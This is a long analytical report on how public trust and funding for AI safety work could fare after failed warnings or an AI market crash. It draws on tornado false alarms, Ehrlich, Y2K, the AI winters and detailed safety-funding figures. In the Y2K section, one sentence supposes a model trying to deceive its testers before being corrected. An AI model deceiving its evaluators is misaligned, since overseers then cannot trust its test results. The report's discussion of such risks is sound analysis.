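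It is also unclear how an area's false-alarm ratio could change what people do if they don't know the ratio. They might copy neighbours who have stopped sheltering, or places with many false alarms might differ in some way the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result, and only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach completed the survey. False alarms probably reduce people's response to tornado warnings, but usually by a modest amount and not everywhere.

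People also judge the reasons for a false alarm. In the telephone survey, 41 per cent described a false alarm as a justified warning of something that didn't happen, and 35 per cent as a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group mentioned lies. To limit scepticism, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) therefore recommends that agencies be open about their warnings.

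### How far the comparison with AI goes

People usually learn within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right, and more warnings will follow. A warning that AI could take control from people may take decades to test, and there are no past takeovers that could be used to improve it. Sheltering from a tornado takes up part of a family's evening, but restricting AI costs companies a great deal of money, which gives them a reason to keep reminding politicians of every failed prediction.

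Tornado warnings also come from one official agency, whereas AI warnings come from researchers, campaigners and company heads who disagree with one another. Tornado casualty figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much trust the AI safety field would lose if a predicted date passed without the predicted event.

The weather research applies more directly to repeated warnings. If a developer or campaigner calls every new model dangerous, the public hears a new warning every few months and can soon see whether anything happened. For a single warning about the distant future, past cases are a better guide, though there are few of them and people remember them because they were unusual.

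### Paul Ehrlich and the famines that did not come

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million in that decade, while new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. The book contained three scenarios that Ehrlich called possibilities rather than predictions, but readers remembered the unqualified prediction at the start. *AI 2027* had a similar problem with its title.

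In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that raw materials would not become scarcer. They chose five metals, worth $1,000 in total, and agreed that the loser would pay the change in their price after inflation. By 1990 all five were cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Katherine Kiel and colleagues concluded in 2010 that Simon had been lucky with the decade, since metal prices swing widely for reasons unrelated to population.

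Ehrlich lost standing with much of the public, but not with other scientists. The year he lost the bet, he won a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology. John Holdren, who had helped choose the metals for the bet, became President Obama's science adviser in 2009.

Population control fared worse than its advocates did. At a United Nations conference in 1984, the Reagan administration said that population growth was neither good nor bad in itself for economic development. Ten years later, governments meeting in Cairo replaced population targets with goals for women's health, education and rights. Ehrlich's failed forecast made population control easier to attack, but forced sterilisation in India and American arguments over abortion probably mattered more. Research on population continued throughout. Critics still cite Ehrlich against other environmental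 warnings, including warnings about climate change from people who never predicted a famine.

### The Year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager publicised the danger in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000". Governments and companies then spent perhaps $300 billion or more finding and fixing faulty code. Little went wrong when the date came, though the United States briefly lost information from some spy satellites, and a British laboratory gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

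Many people decided that the Y2K problem had been a hoax. They pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done less to prepare and had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that all of them benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. The repairs prevented real failures, but some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Nobody could determine how much, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs.

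The reputational damage was uneven. De Jager received abuse even though he had said in 1999 that the worst had been avoided. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, later headed the federal tax agency. Computing as a profession lost little, and the policy had already served its purpose. But "Y2K" became shorthand for an overblown scare, which damaged how people remembered the policy.

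AI safety could face the same difficulty if it succeeds. If a developer finds a model trying to deceive its testers and corrects the problem, the public sees nothing. Publishing detailed records of such discoveries, with enough evidence for outsiders to check them, would defend the field better than asking people to imagine what might have happened. Organisations that kept lists of the date errors they had repaired could at least show that the errors were real.

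### When people's own predictions fail

After a failed prediction, outsiders may stop listening, and the people who made it might refuse to learn from it. The classic source for this second fear is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the most committed members believed more strongly than before and began trying to convert others. Festinger explained this as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with the evidence.

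Thomas Kelly disputed the story in a 2025 paper based on newly opened files from the research. He reports that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date, and that it broke up and stopped recruiting soon after it. He also says the researchers influenced the group, with one observer inventing psychic messages and Riecken letting members treat him as a spiritual authority. Martin kept her wider beliefs and went on reporting messages from higher beings for decades, but the case is no longer good evidence that a failed prophecy makes groups more zealous.

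Other evidence had already suggested a less dramatic pattern. In 1960, members of a Pentecostal church in the United States spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear attack. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden found that they kept their faith when they came out but did not try to convert others.

Philip Tetlock's work on political experts is closer to AI forecasting. Over about twenty years he collected their predictions and asked some of them beforehand how much a given outcome would change their views. Those who turned out to be wrong generally changed their minds less than they had said they would. Many argued that they had almost been right, or were right but too early. An AI forecaster might well say the same in 2031, and could be correct. As the previous section described, Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their published dates both earlier and later, which suggests they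 are not just defending their original forecasts.

### How to word a warning about AI

In the road-salting experiment, people followed the same advice more often when they also saw a probability. This suggests that people don't ignore hedged warnings, which is the usual objection to giving probabilities and a range of dates. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that presenting an uncertain statistic with a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and that a vague statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more.

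In the salting experiment, however, the probability came with clear advice. A warning about AI can also combine an uncertain date with a definite recommendation, such as "There is perhaps a one in five chance of this within five years, so companies should have to report serious incidents now." The students could also learn from experience what a 30 per cent chance of frost meant, which nobody can do with a probability of AI takeover.

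The objection is strongest for small probabilities. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat a chance near zero as no risk at all. Lim and colleagues describe a related bias, in which people focus on the low near-term risk and overlook how it accumulates. Stating the risk over a longer period may help. A constant 3 per cent chance a year, for example, adds up to about 26 per cent over ten years.

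Warnings can separate what is possible from what someone expects. American forecasters issue a tornado watch when conditions could produce a tornado and a warning when one is imminent or already there, and astronomers grade asteroid threats on a scale. AI has no agreed equivalent. It is also hard to make this distinction without losing attention. *The Population Bomb* sold more than two million copies, and it might have sold far fewer if it had described mass famine as one possibility among several.

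The mere possibility of a disaster can justify a precaution that costs little compared with the loss it would prevent. Under the rule in the salting experiment, a precaution that costs a fiftieth of that loss is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 2 per cent. Accident reporting costs relatively little, so its advocates don't need to claim that disaster is likely. A long moratorium on advanced AI would cost more, so its advocates have to show either a higher probability or a much larger loss, and dropping the hedges from their claims wouldn't strengthen that case.

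Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. One might write that if no AI can run a research project for six months without people having to get it back on track by the end of 2032, she will halve her probability of transformative AI by 2040. Opponents could quote this against her, and like Tetlock's experts, she may be tempted to make excuses instead of lowering her estimate. But the promise doesn't make her warning vaguer, so the complaint about hedging mostly doesn't apply. It also gives journalists something to check besides whether a catastrophe has happened. No experiment described here tested whether such promises preserve trust, so the case for them is that they are honest and make mistakes harder to explain away.

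Staying silent can also lower trust. A study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Following Leicht's advice to stay quiet after a crash might keep an advocate from raising another false alarm, but if AI then did serious harm, people could reasonably ask why she had not warned them.

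## What happened to AI research in the funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s

AI researchers lost funding and trust when they failed to deliver what they had promised. Histories of AI usually describe one AI winter from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987, though historians disagree about how bad the first was. Some research continued through both, including work on neural networks that led to today's AI.

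### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. In the 1950s, American military and intelligence agencies wanted computers to translate Russian scientific papers. Researchers from Georgetown University and IBM gave an impressive demonstration in January 1954, but they had built the program for a small set of chosen sentences. Ten years later, programs translating ordinary scientific text produced worse English than the demonstration had.

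In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible reasons to fund the research. It could be an intellectually challenging field relevant to the agency's work, or it could promise early savings or meet a practical need. The committee judged machine translation mainly on practical grounds, and it failed badly. About 500 translators were registered for work in Washington, and the employment service had no full-time vacancies for them. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text, while outside contractors could take as little as 65.

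The committee said the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) puts the amount spent on American translation research nearer $12–13 million, because the $20 million included computer equipment, linguistics and work abroad. He says the committee's report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but he also thinks people exaggerate its effect. Georgetown's project had received no funding since 1963. A group at Wayne State University continued until 1972, and one in Texas lasted until 1975 and restarted three years later with money from Siemens, the German engineering company.

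ALPAC had considered only the American government's need for Russian translations, but other countries had different needs. From 1977 the Canadian system Météo translated weather forecasts from English into French, which was feasible because forecasts use a small vocabulary and simple sentences. The European Commission bought Systran, a descendant of one of the systems whose output ALPAC had criticised.

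Some people worried that the report would end support for computational linguistics too. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, therefore recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that field, spread over four or five centres. Computational linguistics survived, and in 1968 its professional association dropped "machine translation" from its name. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was almost shameful.

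### The Lighthill report and the Pentagon's new rules

Researchers in the rest of AI had made bolder promises. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would soon be able to do everyone's job.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain and mind. He saw little reason to fund the work between them, including general problem-solving and language, which he called "building robots". Some respected scientists had told him that machines might be more intelligent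 than people by 2000. He thought such claims made it fair to compare the field's earlier predictions with its results.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that can choose among ten actions at each step has ten billion possible sequences to consider when planning ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem.

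In a televised debate that year, John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. According to McCarthy, Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too.

Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the Science Research Council had steered him towards its preferred conclusions, and paid him £491.40 for 39 days' work. The council was worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), and researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. But Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he probably needed little persuading.

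Britain's scientific establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The field recovered after a 1982 review, partly under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, now recommended better staff and facilities for AI at Edinburgh.

American AI research depended on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct link to a military function. Congress softened the wording the next year, but DARPA's managers increasingly asked for short-term military results. In 1976 a speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University met DARPA's target of recognising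 about 1,000 words, though only in sentences with a restricted grammar. DARPA still declined to fund the next stage of the work.

AI research that agencies other than ARPA could use was safer from funding cuts. The National Academies describe how the National Institutes of Health and NASA paid for AI suited to medicine and space exploration. Some researchers also changed projects. Peter Hart, for example, turned to a program that helped geologists look for minerals when ARPA's money for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out.

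### Whether the first winter happened

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh argues that AI grew steadily through the 1970s. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. At least seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

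Haigh suspects that the story of an AI winter comes from a few famous laboratories. These laboratories had the most to lose because they had received large ARPA grants with little competition, and their researchers later wrote the memoirs. He also doubts that Lighthill's attack on Edinburgh caused an international collapse.

Membership is an imperfect test, since someone could join the group for a small fee without having research funding. But the figures rule out a general departure from the field. Machine translation, British AI and researchers who relied on generous military grants did lose funding in the 1970s, while people elsewhere kept entering the field.

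### The collapse that AI researchers saw coming

AI became fashionable again with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best known was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for computers into manufacturing plans. It began with 480 rules. The company said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Two firms spun out of MIT sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI.

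Governments also invested in AI. Japan started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for logical reasoning, and eventually spent more than $400 million on it. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded three AI companies, warned that America would fall behind without huge public investment. DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over the next decade on projects including a self-driving military vehicle.

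*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel discussion at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about how the boom might end. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. He thought it unlikely, but some people were already calling it an "AI winter".

His colleague Roger Schank described how it could happen. Large companies were starting AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Pentagon, who would cut research that had nothing to do with the failures. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, disagreed. He thought customers who found AI less useful than they had hoped would adjust their expectations and keep the systems that worked. DARPA's Ron Ohlander expected many AI companies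 to fail but thought government support would continue.

| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because vehicles cannot drive themselves | DARPA abandoned its main vehicle project at the end of 1987; the wider programme faded over several years |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan gets out of computing at once | The project missed its commercial aims but ran for its full ten years |
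| Every start-up fails | Many did; one of the two Lisp computer firms went bankrupt in 1987 and the other in 1993 |
| Large companies lose interest | Many cut their AI groups, but DEC still had 59 technical staff maintaining expert systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Funding fell sharply, but DARPA kept supporting speech recognition |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

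The market for Lisp computers fell in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs well enough. This hurt the makers of specialised hardware even where customers still wanted Lisp.

The deeper problem with expert systems was that companies bought them to save on experts but then had to hire other experts to keep the rules up to date. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, compares them with relational databases, which also came out of universities and start-ups at about that time. Databases became standard business software, while most companies never learned to use expert systems effectively.

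Haigh calls this the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. AI researchers won no Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But some work from the winter won the prize later. Judea Pearl, who won in 2011, published his main book on reasoning with probabilities in 1988. Several groups also worked under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so counting the words "artificial intelligence" exaggerates the decline.

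The winter was also partly local, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. DARPA abandoned its vehicle, but the programme had paid for self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon that later researchers built on. Haigh suggests that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ideas, according to the summary of his next column in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*.

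### How neural networks survived

Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. The simplest version multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could not learn some simple distinctions.

The standard example of a problem that a single-layer network cannot solve is "one or the other but not both". Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The network must output no when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be below zero. It must output yes when either input is on alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then also greater than *t*, so the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem, but nobody at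 the time had a good general way to train one.

The book is often blamed for ending research on neural networks. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the proofs alone did not settle the question. Most leading AI researchers already preferred programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules, and they overestimated what the proofs showed. The approach also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971. Haigh found that one leading AI textbook of the period left neural networks out and another dismissed them in two sentences.

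Researchers kept working on neural networks in places where AI's leaders had less influence. Teuvo Kohonen studied them in Finland, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at Japan's public broadcaster, built one with a layered design similar to those later used to recognise images. Others worked on them in psychology, physics and neuroscience. Even Lighthill had seen value in them as models of the brain.

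Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 under a supervisor who was losing faith in neural networks. He later moved to California, where a group of psychologists with support from the Navy and a private foundation took neural networks seriously. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. This revived interest in the field, but by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods that were easier to analyse and often worked better on the small datasets of the time.

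Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, helped to bring him there. In 2004 it started a programme led by Hinton that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly for meetings and time to work together. From 2006, its members published influential results on training deeper networks. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next best team.

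CIFAR's money achieved a lot because university posts and ordinary research grants already covered most of what the researchers needed. LeCun's networks also had a practical use, reading handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s. The breakthrough also needed large collections of labelled images and fast chips developed for video games. CIFAR gave a scattered group a reason to keep working together, but it could not have revived the field alone.

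This bet is also easy to admire now that it has succeeded. Some funders supported other unfashionable ideas for just as long and got very little. The case for CIFAR's approach is that a funder can afford many such failures at that price.

### What happened to AI's critics

In the early 1960s, many Americans feared that "cybernation", or automation by computers, would take their jobs. Researchers produced about 800 publications on the subject between 1956 and 1963, and President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission. According to a history of AI in Technology's Stories, these fears were already fading by the late 1960s, when it became clear that AI's pioneers could not keep their promises.

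Concern about superhuman AI had even less support. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design ever better machines. Lighthill consulted Good in 1972, but no research group formed to study the danger. The idea stayed in print, but it had no students, grants or research posts until a few people took it up again around 2000.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, criticised AI through both boom and bust. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not replace judges or therapists even if they became able to, and that automatic speech recognition could make it cheap to eavesdrop on everyone. McCarthy attacked the book,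 but Weizenbaum had a permanent post, so he could annoy his colleagues without risking his job, and he had made no forecast that a stall could disprove.

At the 1984 panel, Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, asked AI researchers to take the public's fears seriously. Physicists worried about arms control, he said, so AI researchers could reasonably worry about unemployment and surveillance. The other speakers' prepared remarks were mostly about funding and research.

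Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began as an email discussion about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1981 and became a formal organisation in 1983. Its members criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative, arguing that nobody could test AI well enough to trust it in the confusion of a real war. They made a similar argument against President Reagan's missile defence plan.

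Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) outlived the AI boom because it didn't depend on AI grants and its members cared about more than AI. As the Cold War ended, it turned to privacy and civil liberties. In 1994 it gathered tens of thousands of signatures against the government's proposed Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications but let officials decrypt them. That year, people from its Washington office founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which still exists.

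But CPSR gradually lost members and energy, and it dissolved in 2013, months after Hinton's team won the image contest. Thirty years of work on the social effects of computing had left a lasting institution for privacy campaigners but none for people worried about military AI, just as the technology was becoming powerful enough to make one necessary.

### What applies to safety research now

Today's AI companies are much less exposed to a loss of funding than the laboratories of 1970, which had almost nothing to sell and depended on a few officials for money. The companies have hundreds of millions of users and large revenues. A fall in confidence could still bankrupt some of them, as it did the makers of Lisp computers, but it is unlikely to leave AI research without money.

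Independent safety research looks more like AI did in 1970. It has few funders, and much of its value lies in preventing harm that may be decades away. Reviewers who applied ALPAC's practical test could easily recommend ending it. Researchers who want to keep doing long-term work should agree with funders beforehand on what would count as progress, or a hostile reviewer may choose the measure. They should also have more than one kind of funder, since medical researchers still wanted help with diagnosis when the Pentagon lost interest in general AI.

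Safety work with practical uses would be better protected. Banks and hospitals will need secure, reliable AI whether or not anybody believes in superintelligence, so research on testing could continue as security or quality control. Research on preventing an AI takeover has no comparable customers. Researchers could rename it to win a grant, but the new funder would probably want work that fitted the new name. Machine-translation researchers faced a similar limit, since they could become linguists but linguistics funding was not meant for translation work.

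Schank complained in 1984 that companies were hiring AI researchers faster than universities could train new ones. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for research than people to spend it on. AI companies are similarly drawing in safety researchers, many of whom would need jobs elsewhere if those companies cut their safety teams. A few permanent university posts might therefore be more useful in a bust than a large grant that ends after two years.

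CIFAR's example is encouraging for theorists, whose work is similarly cheap, but less so for people who study the most advanced models. Neural-network researchers could make progress for years on ordinary university computers, while a safety group needs a company's permission to study the inside of its best model. Groups that expect funding to fall could ask for lasting access to older models now, while companies still have the staff to arrange it.

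## Whether money for safety work would survive a downturn

Independent AI safety work has far more money than it had ten years ago. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 the main funders gave more than $550 million. Most of the money comes from a few people who made their fortunes in technology. A crash in AI shares would shrink many of those fortunes, perhaps just as AI companies were laying off their own safety staff.

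### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The amounts below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of grantmakers dated 1 November, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
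| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own assets |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
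| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Various |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply 54 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure is especially rough because Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and some funders give through others. But Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July, said that apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

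A long list of supporters can make a research group look more independent than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI. The first listed is Coefficient, and another, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone, according to its *Support us* page.

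AI companies employ many safety researchers but do not publish what they spend on them. They can also cut this work even when business is good. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both its leaders had left.

Governments pay for a smaller share. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, while Congress allowed the American equivalent up to $10 million in 2024. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million, which is large by these standards but supports a single organisation.

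### How closely donors' wealth follows AI

Moskovitz's fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta, which is one of the biggest spenders on AI. He also invested early in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This reduces their conflict of interest, but while the nonprofit holds the shares, the amount available for charity still depends on Anthropic's share price.

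Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round and has also held much of his wealth in cryptocurrency. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a major cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. Crypto and technology shares fell together in 2022, but they do not always do so. On 3 December 2026, bitcoin dropped to a two-year low while Anthropic's shares reached their highest price since their debut, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO*.

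Anthropic's shares could be the largest new source of donations. On 26 October the company published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors had just cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. An updated filing on 10 November set a valuation target of up to $1.02 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic sets modest $1 trillion IPO valuation target*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Cut Its IPO Target by Hundreds of Billions* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $1.33 trillion for the same price range.

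The two targets differ mostly because they count different shares. The lower one fits the shares already issued, at the top price of $78. The higher one fits a fully diluted count, which includes shares that employees and others may receive later, at the middle price of $74. In the end Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.1 trillion on the first count and $1.5 trillion on the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion from the public sale and $26 billion from a private one. (The Standard's figure of $91 billion is close to what the company had planned to raise before it increased the price and the number of shares.)

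Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three ways Anthropic shares might reach charities. The company has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half its employees pledge shares through a donation scheme, and the company adds one or three shares for each one pledged. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. The seven founders have separately pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can revoke these pledges, according to the S-1.

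Nobody has promised a particular share to AI safety. Anthropic has named help for workers as an example of what its fund might support, and has ruled out lobbying and political donations, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Some employees favour global health or animal welfare. Still, the amounts are large enough that even a small share would matter after a crash. If the $156 billion halved and 5 per cent of the rest went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $390 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

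The outcome could be much worse than a halving, however. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. If its revenue fell far short, its suppliers and lenders would be paid before its shareholders, and a charity holding its shares could get nothing.

### Todd's warning

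Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that AI safety could lose money and public support in the same crash. He estimated from option prices at the time that Nvidia's shares had about a 15 per cent chance of halving within a year. AI safety donors held AI shares, and their other investments would probably fall at the same time, so their capital might halve too. A crash would also make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble.

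Todd also described how the problems could make one another worse, with cuts hurting morale, low morale leading to quarrels, and quarrels attracting hostile press coverage. He thought the damage would probably be smaller than in 2023, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He expected timelines to lengthen in a crash, so the field would have less money but more time. But if AI share prices halved, his own timelines would lengthen by only a couple of years, which would not justify halving the work.

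In later replies to readers, Todd pointed out that spending already under way could keep AI improving for a couple of years after a crash. Safety groups could therefore lose funding well before progress slowed.

The share-price fall of November 2026 tested only part of this argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that Anthropic closed at $81.91 on 24 November. TMTPost's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%* reports a close of $106.45 six days later. Based on the number of shares TechCrunch used, the promised donations were worth about $135 billion on the first date and $175 billion on the second.

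Those swings made little difference to what safety groups could spend that month. Grantmakers usually set their budgets months ahead, so any cut in giving caused by November's events would show up in 2027. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Public opinion did not turn against safety rules.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

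The FTX collapse is a better test because safety groups did lose grants. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably fail to pay many of the grants it had promised.

The Future Fund closed, along with its scheme for letting outside experts make grants with its money. Some grantees had to return grant money. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, and its projects later became separate organisations. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on AI, including on timelines. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023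 with $225,000 in total prizes.

Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for help. But its donors had also lost money, since Meta's shares fell by nearly two thirds in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants on catastrophic risks for about a month and then raised its standards for funding. Independent researchers on small grants suffered for longer, because the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many of them, was still short of money in the autumn of 2023.

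By 2025, Coefficient's annual giving to AI safety was two and a half times the total the Future Fund had ever committed to all its causes. The field had therefore more than recovered within three years, but it had been lucky. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, which made AI safety seem urgent to many more people, and Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023. In an AI bust, interest in AI safety might fall along with donors' wealth, and both could take much longer to recover.

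The head of an animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned from FTX not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Judging by the funding figures, many AI safety groups have had little choice but to rely heavily on one.

### Ways to make the money last

A research group that loses half its income for two years needs a year's spending in reserve to avoid cuts. If it spends $5 million a year, it has to put off $5 million of work while it saves. That work may never happen if transformative AI arrives early.

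Multi-year grants let a group offer people longer contracts. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research, for example, is for more than $70 million over two years. But if a funder pays in instalments and runs out of money, the later ones may not arrive, as happened to Future Fund grantees. Paying the whole grant at the start avoids this, but the funder then can't move the money to a better project.

An endowment could fund safety work for decades, but it would tie up a lot of money. If an institute spends 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it needs $6.25 million to employ one researcher permanently at a total cost of $250,000 a year. The same money would pay for 25 researchers for one year. Endowments would need about $10 billion to provide as much each year as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

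Public funding does not depend directly on donors' portfolios, but governments also make cuts in recessions. Legal protection can make those cuts harder. Governments also choose what to study. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

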